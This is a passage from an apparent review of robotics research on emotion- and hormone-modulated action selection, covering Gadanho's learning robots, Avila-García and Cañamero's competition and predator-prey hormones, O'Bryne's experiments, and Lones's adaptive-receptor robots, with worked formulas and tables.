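Emotions are an obvious candidate for scoring behaviour, since pleasant and unpleasant feelings seem to reward and punish animals. Gadanho first tried this with a controller that chose between primitive actions one step at a time. It failed because the emotions changed on a different time scale from the actions. In the example above, the pain would still be high while the robot was backing away from the wall, so the learning system would punish the actions that were helping it escape.

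Emotional scores worked much better when the robot chose between whole behaviours, such as following a wall. A behaviour lasts for many steps, so the emotion has time to change in response to the consequences. Even then, the robot performed only as well on this task as one that learned from a standard reinforcement function.

The clearest benefit came from using emotions to decide when the robot should choose its next behaviour. A robot moves through continuous space, and its behaviours take varying amounts of time. If the controller interrupts too early, the behaviour has no chance to succeed, but if it waits too long, the robot may keep seeking a light it cannot reach. The timing decision hardly arises in textbook grid problems, where the agent chooses again after each move to a new square.

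Gadanho and Hallam had the robot choose its behaviour again when its emotional state changed significantly. That state combined information about the robot's surroundings and its internal condition, so either a new obstacle or a new need could prompt a new choice. Some roboticists instead write special rules for ending each behaviour, which requires them to know the task in advance. Others interrupt a behaviour whenever the robot's perception changes, but noisy sensor readings change all the time.

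*Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1999) compared emotion-triggered learning with more traditional methods and found that it made learning more efficient. The strongest competitor reconsidered its decisions at regular intervals. The emotional controller outperformed it even at its best interval, and needed substantially less computation. Using the best interval made the comparison fairly demanding, because a badly chosen one would have made almost any alternative look good.

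The evidence for other uses is more tentative. The experiments suggested that emotions might usefully adjust the learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the robot's estimates, and the balance between trying new choices and repeating successful ones. They also suggested that emotions could break the task into smaller problems by focusing the robot's perception on the features that mattered at the time.

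All these experiments took place in a simulator, although a realistic one. They support the claim that emotions can improve a robot's behaviour, particularly its timing. However, they do not show that the hormones were responsible, because they compared controllers with and without a whole emotion system, and the hormones were only one part of it.

### Replacing the emotions with a well-being score

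Gadanho (2003), in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, replaced the detailed emotion model of the earlier design with a "goal system" that does not model emotions explicitly. This system monitors essential variables and calculates a single value for the robot's well-being, which serves as the reinforcement.

Each variable is in one of three states: target, recovery or danger. It leaves the target state when its value becomes deficient, and returns only when the value is optimal again, not merely acceptable. Gadanho compares this to a thermostat. The rule gives the system some persistence without a hormone, because a robot that starts recovering stays in the recovery state until it has fully recovered.

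Well-being, *φ*, has three parts:

*φ* = 0.6 × *s* + Σ (*k* × *w*) + 0.2 × Σ (*p* × *w*)

The first part reflects the robot's present condition. If every variable is on target or improving, *s* is 1. Otherwise, the system takes the variables that are off target and not improving, multiplies each one's deviation by its weight, *w*, and sets *s* to minus the largest result. Deviations lie between 0 and 1.

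The second part responds to changes of state. *k* is 1 when a variable reaches its target state and −1 when it enters the danger state. It is −0.4 when a variable falls from target to recovery and 0.4 when it rises from danger to recovery. The third part responds to cues that predict such a change, and *p* ranges from −1 for a bad prediction to 1 for a good one.

The table follows a robot through a period of low energy, assuming that energy has a weight of 1, its deviation is 0.5 until it starts to rise, and all other variables stay on target.

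| Situation | Condition | Change | Prediction | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy on target | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Energy falls into recovery state | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Energy stays low | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| A cue predicts recovery (*p* = 0.5) | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Energy starts to rise | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Energy returns to target | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The largest reward comes at the moment of recovery and lasts for one step. Gadanho likens reaching a target, or predicting that the robot will reach it, to happiness, and losing a target to sadness. She compares the steadier contribution of the robot's condition to Damasio's background emotions, which reflect how well the body is maintaining homeostasis overall. The goal system also uses the same changes and predictions to trigger the choice of a new behaviour, the role in which emotions had been most useful.

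The new system performed about as well as the old one. This suggests that much of the benefit had come from scoring the robot's condition and detecting important changes, which a formula can do without a loop of feelings and hormones. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hormones, because Gadanho replaced the whole emotion model at once, and the thermostat rule may have supplied some of the persistence the hormones had provided. A designer must also choose the formula's variables, cues and weights. The weights were among the hardest things to set, because they determine how much one need counts against another.

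Gadanho later added a "cognitive system", which learned explicit rules from the robot's experience. Neural networks generalise from one situation to similar ones, so they can fail to distinguish two situations that are alike but in which the same behaviour has opposite results. The rules recorded such cases separately and could correct the network's choice. In tests on a task with several conflicting goals, both systems contributed to the robot's learning. Gadanho still called the network and its goal system the "emotion system", although it no longer contained a model of any particular emotion.

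## Hormones that change what a robot perceives

Avila-García and Cañamero isolated the effect of a hormone better than Gadanho's comparison had, by keeping their Lego robot's controller and adding one hormone to it. The hormone changed what the robot perceived rather than selecting a behaviour or introducing a new one, and the same controller then made different choices.

Their 2005 paper in the SSAISB proceedings describes two experiments of this kind. In a contest over heat and food, a hormone altered the robots' exteroception. In a chase between a predator and its prey, another hormone altered the prey's interoception, so that it perceived damage it had not suffered.

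### A contest over heat and food

Alone in the arena, the Lego robot could stay alive by moving between bright and dark patches. Avila-García and Cañamero then added a second robot with the same needs. Because a robot had to stand on a patch to use it, each could now block the other's way. Cañamero recalls that robots with the original controller died easily in these conditions.

One cause was excessive opportunism. A robot kept using the patch it was on while its other need became more urgent, and then ran out of time to reach the other resource. The other cause was obstruction. A rival might already occupy the patch a robot needed, or might bump into the robot and push it off the patch. The robot responded to bumps only with its obstacle-avoidance reflex, which was suitable for walls but not for competitors.

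A designer could have added one behaviour for fighting and another for fleeing. Avila-García and Cañamero instead treated the failures as a problem of attention, and used a hormone to change which stimuli affected the robot. They calculated its concentration, *c*, as follows:

*c* = risk of death + perception of the rival

Risk of death rises as the robot's energy or temperature approaches its lethal limit. Perception of the rival ranges from 0 to 1. If risk of death has the same range, the hormone concentration lies between 0 and 2.

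The hormone lowers *α*, the weight on external cues in the motivation formula:

*α* = max(1 − *c*, 0)

The paper prints "min" where this formula has "max". With "min", *α* could never rise above zero, but according to the text *α* drops as risk rises, so "min" must be an error.

The hormone also makes the robot ignore its bumpers, but only at concentrations between 1 and 2. When no rival is in view, the concentration cannot exceed 1, so the robot still avoids walls. When the robot faces a rival while close to death, the concentration is near 2, which is too high to make it ignore its bumpers. The table gives four cases, assuming that the upper cut-off is somewhat below 2.

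| Risk of death | Rival in view | Concentration | Weight on cues (*α*) | Bumpers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Active | Uses whatever is near |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Active | Pursues its greater need |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Ignored | Pushes the rival |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 | Active | Backs away on contact |

A rival can make the robot from the earlier example leave its food. The robot has a temperature deficit of 0.6 and an energy deficit of 0.5. Suppose its risk of death equals the larger deficit, 0.6. With no rival in view, *α* is 0.4. The motivation to feed is then 0.66 and the motivation to warm up is 0.62, so the robot stays. If a rival comes partly into view and adds 0.4 to the concentration, *α* falls to zero. The motivations drop to the deficits themselves, 0.5 for feeding and 0.6 for warming up, and the robot leaves to look for heat.

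In Avila-García and Cañamero's experiments, a robot that detected its competitor approaching stopped feeding or warming up and drove straight towards it. On contact, a robot at some risk of death turned away, because its bumpers still worked. A robot at no such risk kept driving and pushed the competitor. The controller had only four behaviours (avoiding obstacles, warming up, feeding and searching), so the pushing was ordinary forward movement without the reflex that would normally have stopped it.

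A drawback of adding the two quantities is that different situations can produce the same total. A safe robot directly facing a rival might have a concentration of 0.2 + 1, or 1.2. A robot in considerable danger with a rival half in view might have 0.7 + 0.5, which is also 1.2. The controller would ignore the bumpers in both cases, although the second robot has much more to lose from a fight.

Avila-García and Cañamero ran the experiment 16 times. Each run had 1,200 steps of 260 milliseconds and lasted about five minutes. They report that the hormone restored stable, viable cycles of activity. Their 2004 paper, *Using hormonal feedback to modulate action selection in a competitive scenario*, contains the measurements behind this conclusion, while the 2005 paper concentrates on the behaviour. The 2005 paper is therefore better evidence of how pushing and retreating can arise than of how much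 the hormone improves survival.

### A hormone without decay

The equation for the competition hormone lacks the decay constant usual in artificial hormones, and the controller calculates the concentration afresh at every step. When the rival leaves the robot's view, its contribution disappears at once. Only the risk of death changes slowly, because the robot's deficits do. *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments* (O’Bryne, 2013), a doctoral thesis that builds on these experiments, describes the hormone as decaying over time, but the 2005 equation does not include this.

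Accounts of the robots' senses differ too. In the 2005 paper, the robot has a separate stimulus for its competitor and can detect the competitor approaching. In her 2019 retrospective, Cañamero writes that the robots could perceive each other only by bumping into each other, exactly as they perceived a wall, and that the robot's internal state alone determined hormone release. In her account, a robot in great need and at high risk of death paid less attention to the resource it did not need. If its need was great but its risk of death was still low, it ignored its bumpers.

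A robot that cannot distinguish a rival from a wall may push either one. Cañamero notes that pushing helped only when it removed a competitor from a resource the robot needed, and otherwise had no effect or did harm. A robot stuck in a corner could keep driving into the wall until it died, unable to reach the food or heat it needed. She compares this to misdirected aggression in animals.

The 2005 design should prevent that death because it has a sensor that recognises the rival. A wall does not raise the perception of a rival, so the bumpers stay active. In a robot with the same body but no such sensor, a hormone that switches off a protective reflex can be lethal.

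### A prey robot that perceives damage in advance

In the other experiment, Avila-García and Cañamero turned one robot into a predator and the other into its prey. They gave the prey a third essential variable, integrity, representing the condition of its tissue. The predator chased the prey and reduced its integrity by touching a wire ring around its body. The prey could recover in a "nest" in one corner of the arena. Each step of recovery reduced its integrity deficit by 1.0 but added 0.4 to its energy and temperature deficits, twice as much as a step spent searching.

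The original controller did badly here because it could not anticipate an attack. Its motivations depended on deficits, so the prey robot had no motivation to go to the nest until it was damaged, even with the predator in view. According to Cañamero, making the prey faster was not a satisfactory solution because the predator still damaged and interrupted it often.

Simply adding the sight of the predator to the motivation for the nest would have done little. The prey's sensor pointed forwards, and the predator seldom passed in front of it. Avila-García and Cañamero needed the effect of a brief sighting to last, and so they used Neal and Timmis's equations for release and decay. The release rate was 0.25 and the decay constant 0.98, with a cap of 100 on the concentration, *c*:

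*c*(*t* + 1) = min(0.98 × *c*(*t*) + 0.25 × *s*, 100)

Here *s* is the strength of the predator stimulus. The hormone then raises the integrity deficit, *d*, that the robot perceives:

perceived *d* = min(*d* + 0.005 × *c*, 1)

The paper prints "max" in both formulas, but the text describes 100 and 1 as upper limits, which requires "min". With "max", the concentration could never fall below 100, and the robot would always perceive itself to be at the point of death. O’Bryne, who used the same mechanism, prints the limits correctly.

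The hormone concentration also depends on the scale of the stimulus. If *s* ran only from 0 to 1, the concentration could never rise above 0.25 / (1 − 0.98), or 12.5. If *s* runs from 0 to 100, as on the graph in the 2005 paper, a full-strength sighting releases 25 units per step, and the hormone reaches its cap in five steps. O'Bryne's release rate of 25 for a stimulus of 1 has the same effect.

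When the hormone is at its cap, an undamaged robot perceives an integrity deficit of 0.5. Once the predator is out of view, this false deficit halves in about 34 steps, or 9 seconds. Whether it sends the robot to the nest depends on the robot's other needs. Suppose the robot is feeding with an energy deficit of 0.3, a food cue of 0.8 and *α* at 0.5. Its motivation to feed is 0.42, but the hormone gives it a motivation of 0.5 to find the nest, so it leaves the food. The table shows what happens as the robot searches with no nest in view and its energy deficit grows by 0.002 per step.

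| Time since the predator left view | Motivation to find the nest | Motivation to feed, no food in view | Motivation to feed, standing on food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 10 steps (2.6 seconds) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 20 steps (5.2 seconds) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 34 steps (8.8 seconds) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The robot keeps looking for the nest for about five seconds if it meets no food on the way, but it stops to eat if it crosses a food patch after as little as two seconds. Seeing the nest would strengthen the motivation to go there. Resting in the nest cannot remove the part of the perceived deficit that the hormone causes, because only time lowers the hormone's concentration. An intact robot that reaches the nest therefore stays until the hormone has faded or another need has become stronger.

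Avila-García and Cañamero tested the robot in 16 runs of 1,600 steps, so each version of the controller ran for almost two hours in total. The prey with the hormone spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering in it. It also stopped feeding and warming up significantly more often before it had satisfied the need. The hormone protected the robot through these interruptions, although in the contest between equals they had been one of the faults it was meant to correct.

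The paper reports better viability with the hormone, but again leaves the detailed figures to another publication. It does not compare the hormone with other ways of remembering a predator, such as a timer that keeps the robot near its nest for ten seconds after a sighting. The experiment therefore supports using a lasting internal signal, but does not show that the signal has to fade as a hormone does.

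### Aggression, fear and anxiety

Avila-García and Cañamero describe the competing robots in emotional words, but present these as an outside observer's interpretation. A robot that pushes its rival looks aggressive, and one that turns away on contact looks afraid. Leaving a patch to confront the rival could look like protecting resources.

The mechanism supports the word "aggression" better than "fearful". The hormone causes the pushing called "aggression", which would not occur if the bumpers worked normally. The "fearful" retreat is the same reflex that turns a robot away from a wall, and robots without any hormone also have it. The hormone contributes by not interfering with this reflex when the robot is at risk. If the account in Cañamero's retrospective is right, the robot does not register that the obstacle is a rival, so neither word can describe an attitude towards one.

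The 2005 paper suggests the terms "fleeing" and "apprehension" for the prey. "Fleeing" is a loose description, because the hormone raises the robot's motivation to recover, which sends it looking for the nest even if the predator is in the way. "Apprehension" fits more closely. Researchers on animal behaviour use the term when an animal pays less attention to other activities, such as foraging, as it spends more time on defence. The prey's longer recovery times and interrupted meals match that definition, and an experimenter can measure both.

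Cañamero later called the system a simple model of phenomena underlying the anticipatory role of "anxiety". The hormone anticipates harm in the sense that it changes the robot's behaviour before any damage occurs. It also persists after the predator is out of sight, a property that Fellous's theory of emotion as neuromodulation is meant to explain. But the robot doesn't predict where the predator will go or how likely an attack is. It only has a raised damage reading, which is usually useful because a predator seen recently is probably still nearby. The label "anxiety" fits that function, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether the robot feels anxious.

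### The same hormone in a different body

A hormone that acts on perception can work only with the information the body supplies. In *The importance of the body in affect-modulated action selection*, O'Bryne, Cañamero and Murray therefore examined how the hormone's effects depend on whether a prey robot senses only what touches it or can also sense things at a distance. Claire O'Bryne studied the question further in her thesis, using newer Lego robots in an arena 1.2 metres square. The prey needed food, water and a nest. One attack removed half its maximum integrity, so two in quick succession would usually kill it.

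O'Bryne compared a "blind" prey with a "seeing" one, each with and without the hormone. The blind prey released the hormone only after an attack had damaged it. The seeing prey had an ultrasonic sensor and could also release the hormone when it detected the predator at a distance. Without the hormone, the seeing prey used the same sensor to trigger its avoidance reflex, so the experiment compared the hormone with an immediate response to the predator rather than with no response. The predator in this experiment was blind and found its prey by chance.

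Each type of prey had ten runs of up to 3,000 steps. On average, the hormone lengthened the life of the seeing prey and shortened that of the blind prey, but neither difference was statistically significant. The direction of the results makes sense, because a previously intact prey already perceives an integrity deficit of 0.5 after an attack. Releasing 25 units of hormone raises this to 0.625, which gives the robot no new warning and may keep it from eating. Without the hormone, the blind prey often carried on as before. O'Bryne observed that this was a reasonable strategy, because the blind predator often rested or missed the prey after an attack.

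O'Bryne used four measures of viability from Avila-García's thesis. Life span is the fraction of the allotted steps that the robot survives. Overall comfort is how close its essential variables stay, on average, to their ideal values, and physiological balance is how evenly the deficits are spread. Risk of death, which had been an input to the competition hormone, here measures how much of its life the robot spends at each distance from death. O'Bryne divided that distance, given by the robot's largest deficit at each step, into ten bands.

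The comfort and balance scores can mislead. Both are averages over only the steps a robot was alive, so a prey killed early, while still well fed, can score as well as one that survived to the end. A robot equally close to starvation, dehydration and fatal injury would have perfect balance. In a later experiment, prey living alone scored lower on balance than prey living with a predator, because their integrity stayed at its maximum while their other variables fell. O'Bryne found significant interactions between the hormone and the prey's senses on both measures, but these are weaker evidence of a benefit than longer survival would be.

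### Stronger predators and stronger hormones

In her next experiment, O'Bryne also varied the predator. A seeing predator followed an infrared ball mounted on the prey, while a blind one searched at random as before. She set the hormone's release to one of four values from 0 to 100. At 100, a single detection raised the hormone to its cap.

O'Bryne also changed how the hormone decayed. Under the original rule, prey that had started for the nest were easily distracted by food or water, as expected from the figures for the hungry robot. She called this a very short "emotional memory" and replaced the constant fractional decay with an S-shaped curve that kept the hormone effective for longer. She did not compare the two rules within one experiment, so her results do not show how much this change helped.

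The experiment had 15 runs for each of the 16 combinations of prey, predator and release. The release with the longest average life span was as follows.

| Prey | Predator | Release with the longest average life |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Blind | 0 (no hormone) |
| Blind | Seeing | 25 |
| Seeing | Blind | 25 |
| Seeing | Seeing | 25 |

The weakest of the three active doses did best in every pairing except the one where neither robot could see. At the highest dose, even blind prey facing a blind predator spent most of its time in its nest or searching for it, and ate and drank mainly when it came across a resource by chance. Against the seeing predator, prey given any dose of the hormone tended to outlive prey given none. O'Bryne concluded that the mechanism is most useful when a predator is both dangerous and predictable, because a sighting or an attack is then a good guide to what will happen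 next.

The statistical support for this pattern is mixed. The predator's ability had a clear effect on life span, but when O'Bryne measured life span in steps, the hormone's strength did not interact significantly with either robot's abilities. When she measured it in minutes, the hormone's strength had a significant effect, which also depended on the prey's senses. The two measures differ because some actions, such as avoiding an obstacle, take longer than others. Because she made many comparisons across several measures, some significant results are likely to arise by chance, so the advantage of the lowest dose needs a separate test.

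### Matching the hormone to the threat

The best dose also depended on the rule for releasing the hormone. Until then, a distant glimpse of the predator had released as much hormone as an attack. In a further 90 runs with seeing prey, O'Bryne made the release depend on distance, so that a predator more than 30 centimetres away caused a smaller release and an attack caused the full one. As the dose increased, average life span tended to fall with the fixed rule but rise with the graded one. This interaction was strongly significant, whether she measured life span in steps or in minutes.

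A likely reason is that a strong fixed release makes the prey abandon its food to escape a predator that may never reach it. With graded release, the prey responds most strongly only when the danger is greatest. O'Bryne noticed that prey with graded release were less ready to give up food they had struggled to find, and that their behaviour looked less like "panic". The same high dose could therefore help or harm, depending on how well the amount released matched the threat.

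O'Bryne finally let the hormone affect movement as well as perception, so that the prey moved faster as the hormone level rose. The prey did much better with a large visual field than with a small one, and when it had both wide vision and variable speed, its behaviour looked to her most like an animal fleeing danger. In the main comparison, however, the prey used no extra energy or water when it moved faster. An animal or a battery-powered robot would use more energy, and O'Bryne only modelled extra consumption in a version outside the main analysis.

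## Receptors that change with experience

In O'Bryne's experiments, the best hormone dose depended on the threat, and she had to choose the dose before each run. A robot that adjusted its own sensitivity to a hormone would depend less on that choice. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017), in *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, built such a robot, in which each receptor becomes more sensitive when exposed to a lot of its own hormone and less sensitive when exposed to little. Two robots that start identical can therefore come to respond differently to the same hormone level.

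### Three layers of control

The robot is a Koala, a wheeled machine with 16 infrared sensors and a camera that picks out coloured balls. Its controller has three layers, and Lones and colleagues could run it with only the first, the first two, or all three.

The first layer regulates three essential variables. Energy and health each have an ideal value of 100. Energy, a simulated counter, falls by one unit per second until the robot reaches a pink ball. Health falls when the infrared sensors detect something touching the robot, and blue balls restore it. Temperature has an ideal value of 0, and the robot dies if it reaches 100. It rises with wheel speed and the heat of the surroundings, and falls by 5 per cent at each step, 16 times a second. At a constant speed, the temperature settles at a level proportional to speed times climate, so a robot in a climate twice as hot must halve its speed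 to stay at the same temperature.

Energy and health each produce a drive, but temperature does not. Instead, it weakens the other two:

drive = deficit / temperature

An energy deficit of 40 gives a drive of 2 when the robot's temperature is 20, but only 0.5 when it is 80. The controller multiplies the drives by the cues the robot detects in eight directions, subtracts a term for avoiding nearby objects, and converts the result into wheel speeds. It has no separate behaviours such as feeding or pushing. The robot pushes an obstacle when its attraction to a ball behind the obstacle exceeds the avoidance term.

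The second layer adds four hormones. Three of them, which Lones and colleagues call endocrine hormones, signal the deficits: E1 for energy, H1 for health and T1 for temperature. Each gland releases hormone in proportion to its deficit, and the drive becomes:

drive = (*S* × *h*) / (*S*ₜ × *h*ₜ)

Here *h* is the concentration of E1 or H1 and *S* is the sensitivity of its receptor, while *h*ₜ and *S*ₜ are the same quantities for T1. In the two-layer robot, every sensitivity stays at 1.

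The fourth hormone, D1, is a neurohormone released in proportion to the sum of the drives. It divides the avoidance term and multiplies the wheel speeds, so a robot in great need moves faster and pushes more readily. D1 weakens the response to every obstacle by degrees, whereas the hormone in the Lego robots switched off only the bumpers.

These hormones do not last long. In the 2017 paper, each release persists for a random number of steps. Lones's doctoral thesis, *Hormonal modulation of developmental plasticity in an epigenetic robot* (2016), gives a decay constant of 0.95, or a half-life of less than a second. Any longer memory has to come from the third layer, which changes the receptors.

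### A feedback loop that needs a limit

The 2017 paper gives this rule for a receptor's sensitivity:

*S*(*t* + 1) = *S*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) / *σ*

Lones and colleagues say the constant *σ* sets the speed of the process. In the formula, it is also the threshold between growth and decline. The table shows what happens to a receptor that starts at 1 when *σ* is 10 and the hormone stays constant.

| Hormone concentration | After 1 step | After 1 second (16 steps) | After 10 seconds (160 steps) |
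|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.00000005 |

This is positive feedback, because each change multiplies the one before. The sensitivity would end a run of 10,000 steps within a factor of ten of its starting value only if the geometric mean of the hormone concentration were within about 0.02 per cent of *σ*. A single step with no hormone would permanently reduce the sensitivity to zero.

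The robot's behaviour partly limits how sensitive its receptors become. A more sensitive energy receptor strengthens the drive to feed, feeding reduces the energy deficit, and the gland then releases less E1. This works only when the robot can find food. The drive formula also helps, since growth in the temperature receptor's sensitivity offsets growth in that of the other two. Neither effect seems precise enough to hold the sensitivities steady for ten minutes.

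*Epigenetic adaptation in action selection environments with temporal dynamics* describes an earlier version of the robot, in which experience altered the glands of the endocrine hormones and the receptor of the neurohormone. Lones, Cañamero and Lewis allowed these changes only during the first three minutes of each run, by analogy with critical periods in animal development. The 2017 paper mentions no such time limit.

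The thesis gives a different rule, which adds *h*/*σ* to the sensitivity at each step instead of multiplying by it. Sensitivity then grows steadily rather than explosively. But it can never fall, and the thesis reports receptors that became less sensitive, so the published formulas are an unreliable guide to the program that ran. The experiments are better evidence for the general idea of receptors that adapt to their hormone than for either equation.

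### Why the robot is called "epigenetic"

In biology, an epigenetic change alters how strongly a cell uses a gene without changing the DNA sequence. Cells can do this by attaching small chemical groups to the DNA, a process called methylation. Studies have linked hormone exposure to such changes, including changes in the number of hormone receptors. Roboticists also use the word in another sense. "Epigenetic robotics" usually means the study of robots that develop by interacting with their surroundings. This idea comes from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described how infants' thinking develops.

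Lones uses "epigenetic" in its biological sense, but his robot has no genes, and he says that he does not model methylation. He models only the resulting change in a receptor's sensitivity. More detailed versions needed too much computation for the robot, and in early simulations they behaved much like the simple one. The model also leaves out inheritance, which some biologists consider essential to epigenetics, since nothing passes from one robot to another.

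Lones notes that in animals, prolonged high levels of stress hormones are associated with *fewer* receptors for them, the reverse of the robot's rule. Those receptors help to shut the stress response down, so losing them can still make the response stronger. The robot's overall reaction may therefore resemble the animal's even though the mechanism differs. "Epigenetic" here means only that experience has a lasting effect on how strongly a hormone acts.

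### Six environments

Lones and colleagues tested all three versions of the controller in an arena two metres square. Each controller had ten runs in each of four environments and 15 in each of the other two, where the runs were divided equally among three conditions. A run lasted 10,000 steps, or about ten minutes, unless the robot died first.

They scored the robots by comfort level, the average of energy, health and 100 minus temperature, scaled to between 0 and 1. A robot with energy at 80, health at 70 and temperature at 30 scores 0.73. A dead robot scores 0 for the rest of the run, unlike in O'Bryne's averages. But two good values can still offset a severe deficit in the third. A robot on the verge of starvation, with energy at 5, health at 100 and temperature at 5, scores 0.67.

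The table gives the deaths that the paper and thesis report, and the behaviour of the robot with all three layers.

| Environment | Runs per controller | Deaths: basic | Deaths: hormones | Deaths: hormones and changing receptors | Behaviour with changing receptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in easy reach | 10 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Stays beside the energy source |
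| Light objects in the way | 10 | 10 | 3 | None reported | Repairs itself, then pushes hard |
| Moving balls | 10 | 10 | None reported | None reported | Waits, then pounces |
| Hot and cold periods | 10 | 10 | 3 | None | Rests through the heat or stays by the energy source |
| Scarce resource or hot climate | 15 | 4 | None reported | None reported | Favours the scarce resource |
| Energy available briefly each minute | 15 | 15 | 7 | 1 | Moves promptly to energy |

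The pushing behaviour developed because balls that were visible but out of reach kept the drives high, which raised D1 and made its receptor more sensitive. The robot pushed more, lost health in the collisions and released more H1. The health receptor then became more sensitive, so the robot began to repair itself before it pushed. It pushed at an average of 230 millimetres per second, compared with 150 for the robot with fixed receptors and 60 for the basic robot. According to the thesis, the robot lost about 12 per cent less health from the harder pushes because the contact was shorter.

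Occasionally, the robot saw a ball reflected in the arena's wall and pushed against the wall. It stopped after three or four seconds, when its falling health restored the avoidance response. Cañamero's Lego robots, by contrast, could push against a wall until they died.

When the balls moved, early chases made the robot overheat, and its temperature receptor became more sensitive. It then stayed still until a ball came within about 12 centimetres. Because it had cooled down while waiting, it could set off at full speed.

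| Controller | Successful chases | Average chase | Time spent chasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13% | 12 seconds | 67% |
| Hormones | 72% | 14 seconds | 28% |
| Hormones and changing receptors | 87% | 4 seconds | 7% |

The alternating climate produced two types of robot from the same starting point. In seven runs, the robot lost health in early collisions, and it then restored its energy and health during the cold period and stayed still during the heat. In the other three, it avoided early damage, stayed near the energy source and kept feeding. Later damage, or the lack of it, did not appear to change a robot's type. Chance events early in a run thus produced the individual differences in hormone sensitivity that Brooks had left out of Attila.

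### How much the receptors contributed

The reported deaths total 49 in 70 runs for the basic robot, 13 for the robot with hormones and 1 for the robot whose receptors could change. Most of the improvement in survival thus came with the second layer, the hormones. Part of this improvement may be due to speed, since the basic robot had no D1 and could not accelerate when its needs became urgent.

The third layer made the clearest difference when energy was available only briefly. The robot with changing receptors reached the energy source on 84 per cent of the occasions when the source appeared, compared with 62 per cent for the robot with fixed receptors and 17 per cent for the basic one. The fixed-receptor robot sometimes went to repair itself while energy was available, because equal levels of E1 and H1 had equal effects on it. In the changing-receptor robot, scarcity had made the energy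 receptor more sensitive, so the robot usually went for energy before repair.

In several conditions, the extra layers added little. All three robots coped when the balls were within easy reach, and the most complex robot was only slightly more comfortable than the others. In a constantly hot climate, all three had similar comfort levels. When energy was available for 30 seconds in every minute, the two robots with hormones did about equally well. Their results differed only when Lones and colleagues shortened the window to 20 and then 10 seconds.

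Some of the differences in deaths are also weak evidence on their own. If three deaths were spread at random across 20 runs, all three would be in the fixed-receptor group about one time in ten. The earlier paper by Lones and colleagues reports the same numbers of deaths for the changing climate and the brief energy supply, so it may describe the same runs and should not count as a replication.

The robot with fixed receptors had every sensitivity set to 1, which may have suited none of the harder environments. Lones and colleagues did not test a fixed robot with the sensitivities that the adapting robot had reached by the end of its runs. If such a robot had done as well as the adapting one, the advantage would have come from having the right settings, and the adapting receptors would have helped by finding those settings without a designer.

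### Allostasis and tolerance

Lones and colleagues describe the robot's adaptation as allostasis, the process of keeping the body viable by adjusting how it regulates itself as demands change. Homeostasis corrects departures from a set point, whereas allostasis may move the set point or change the strength of the response, often before the demand arrives. For example, a runner's blood pressure can rise before the race starts.

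The thesis uses the term more loosely, for any system whose motivations change with its internal condition to restore balance, so even the basic robot qualifies. The changing receptors fit the stricter meaning better. The ideal energy level remains 100, but the robot's past determines how strongly it reacts to a given shortfall. The robot therefore behaves as if the future will resemble the past, although it makes no explicit prediction.

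One result is tolerance. Where energy is plentiful, E1 stays low, its receptor becomes less sensitive, and the robot lets its energy fall further before feeding. Lones points out that this undermines comfort as a measure, because a robot that sensibly ignores a harmless deficit scores worse than one that keeps replenishing its energy.

Another case of tolerance is harder to explain. In *From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development*, Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) describe a robot that at first sought a resource whenever a variable fell below about 90 per cent. After some time fending for itself, it waited until the level was around 60 per cent and switched between goals less often. They attribute the change to the robot having grown used to lower levels. But lower levels release more hormone, and under their rule more hormone should make the receptors more sensitive unless its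 concentration stays below *σ*.

### The effects of early experience

If receptors store experience, a robot's early experience should still affect how it behaves in new surroundings. Lones tested this in his thesis after replacing D1 with two hormones, "stress" and "curiosity". Stress rises with the robot's deficits and with unpleasant stimulation. Curiosity rises with pleasant stimulation and recovery, but stress suppresses its release. The robot approaches unfamiliar things when curiosity is high and avoids them when stress is high.

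One robot spent 20 minutes in a cramped area with confusing surfaces and hard-to-find resources. An identical robot spent the same time in a roomier area with easier rewards. Lones then tested both in the same ordinary laboratory, in ten runs of 15 minutes each. The robot from the harsh area followed walls and stayed in corners, and its stress responses lasted about 60 per cent longer. The other robot explored the whole room. In separate tests with a person, the first robot tolerated only slow stroking and lost interest within about 30 seconds, while the second accepted faster movements and chased a thrown ball.

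The difference outlasted the conditions that had caused it, as the receptor model predicts. But Lones tested only one upbringing of each kind in the repeated runs and did not include a robot with fixed receptors for comparison.

The 2016 study tested whether early experience also affects learning. It added a neural network that learns how each object affects the robot's energy, health and temperature, and grows new nodes when the robot meets new stimuli. In a 2014 paper, the same group had trained such a network in advance and then frozen it, but in the 2016 study the network kept learning throughout. The curiosity hormone strengthens the influence of weak, unfamiliar connections, while the stress hormone strengthens the influence of well-established ones.

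Lones, Lewis and Cañamero raised the robot in three environments, for one hour each. All three versions spent the first ten minutes with a caregiver who brought them resources. After that, the first could move freely around an ordinary laboratory. The second had the same laboratory with stacks of tin cans and two small moving robots added, and the third stayed in a cardboard box with its resources in front of it.

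The robot in the enriched laboratory learned to knock over a stack of cans and wait. When the caregiver came in to rebuild the stack, the robot approached the caregiver, whom its network rated as highly novel. It repeated this sequence 11 times in the last six minutes.

Afterwards, each robot took four tests of ten trials each. In the first, it chose between its usual energy source and a white robot dog that recharged it four times as fast. The second test replaced the white dog with a black one the robot had never used. In the third, modelled on a test of whether infants know that hidden objects still exist, the experimenters hid a resource behind cans as the robot approached. In the last, they altered the robot's sensor readings so that a ball seemed to shrink as the robot came closer, and measured how long the robot attended to the ball.

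| Test | Enriched laboratory | Ordinary laboratory | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the white dog | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
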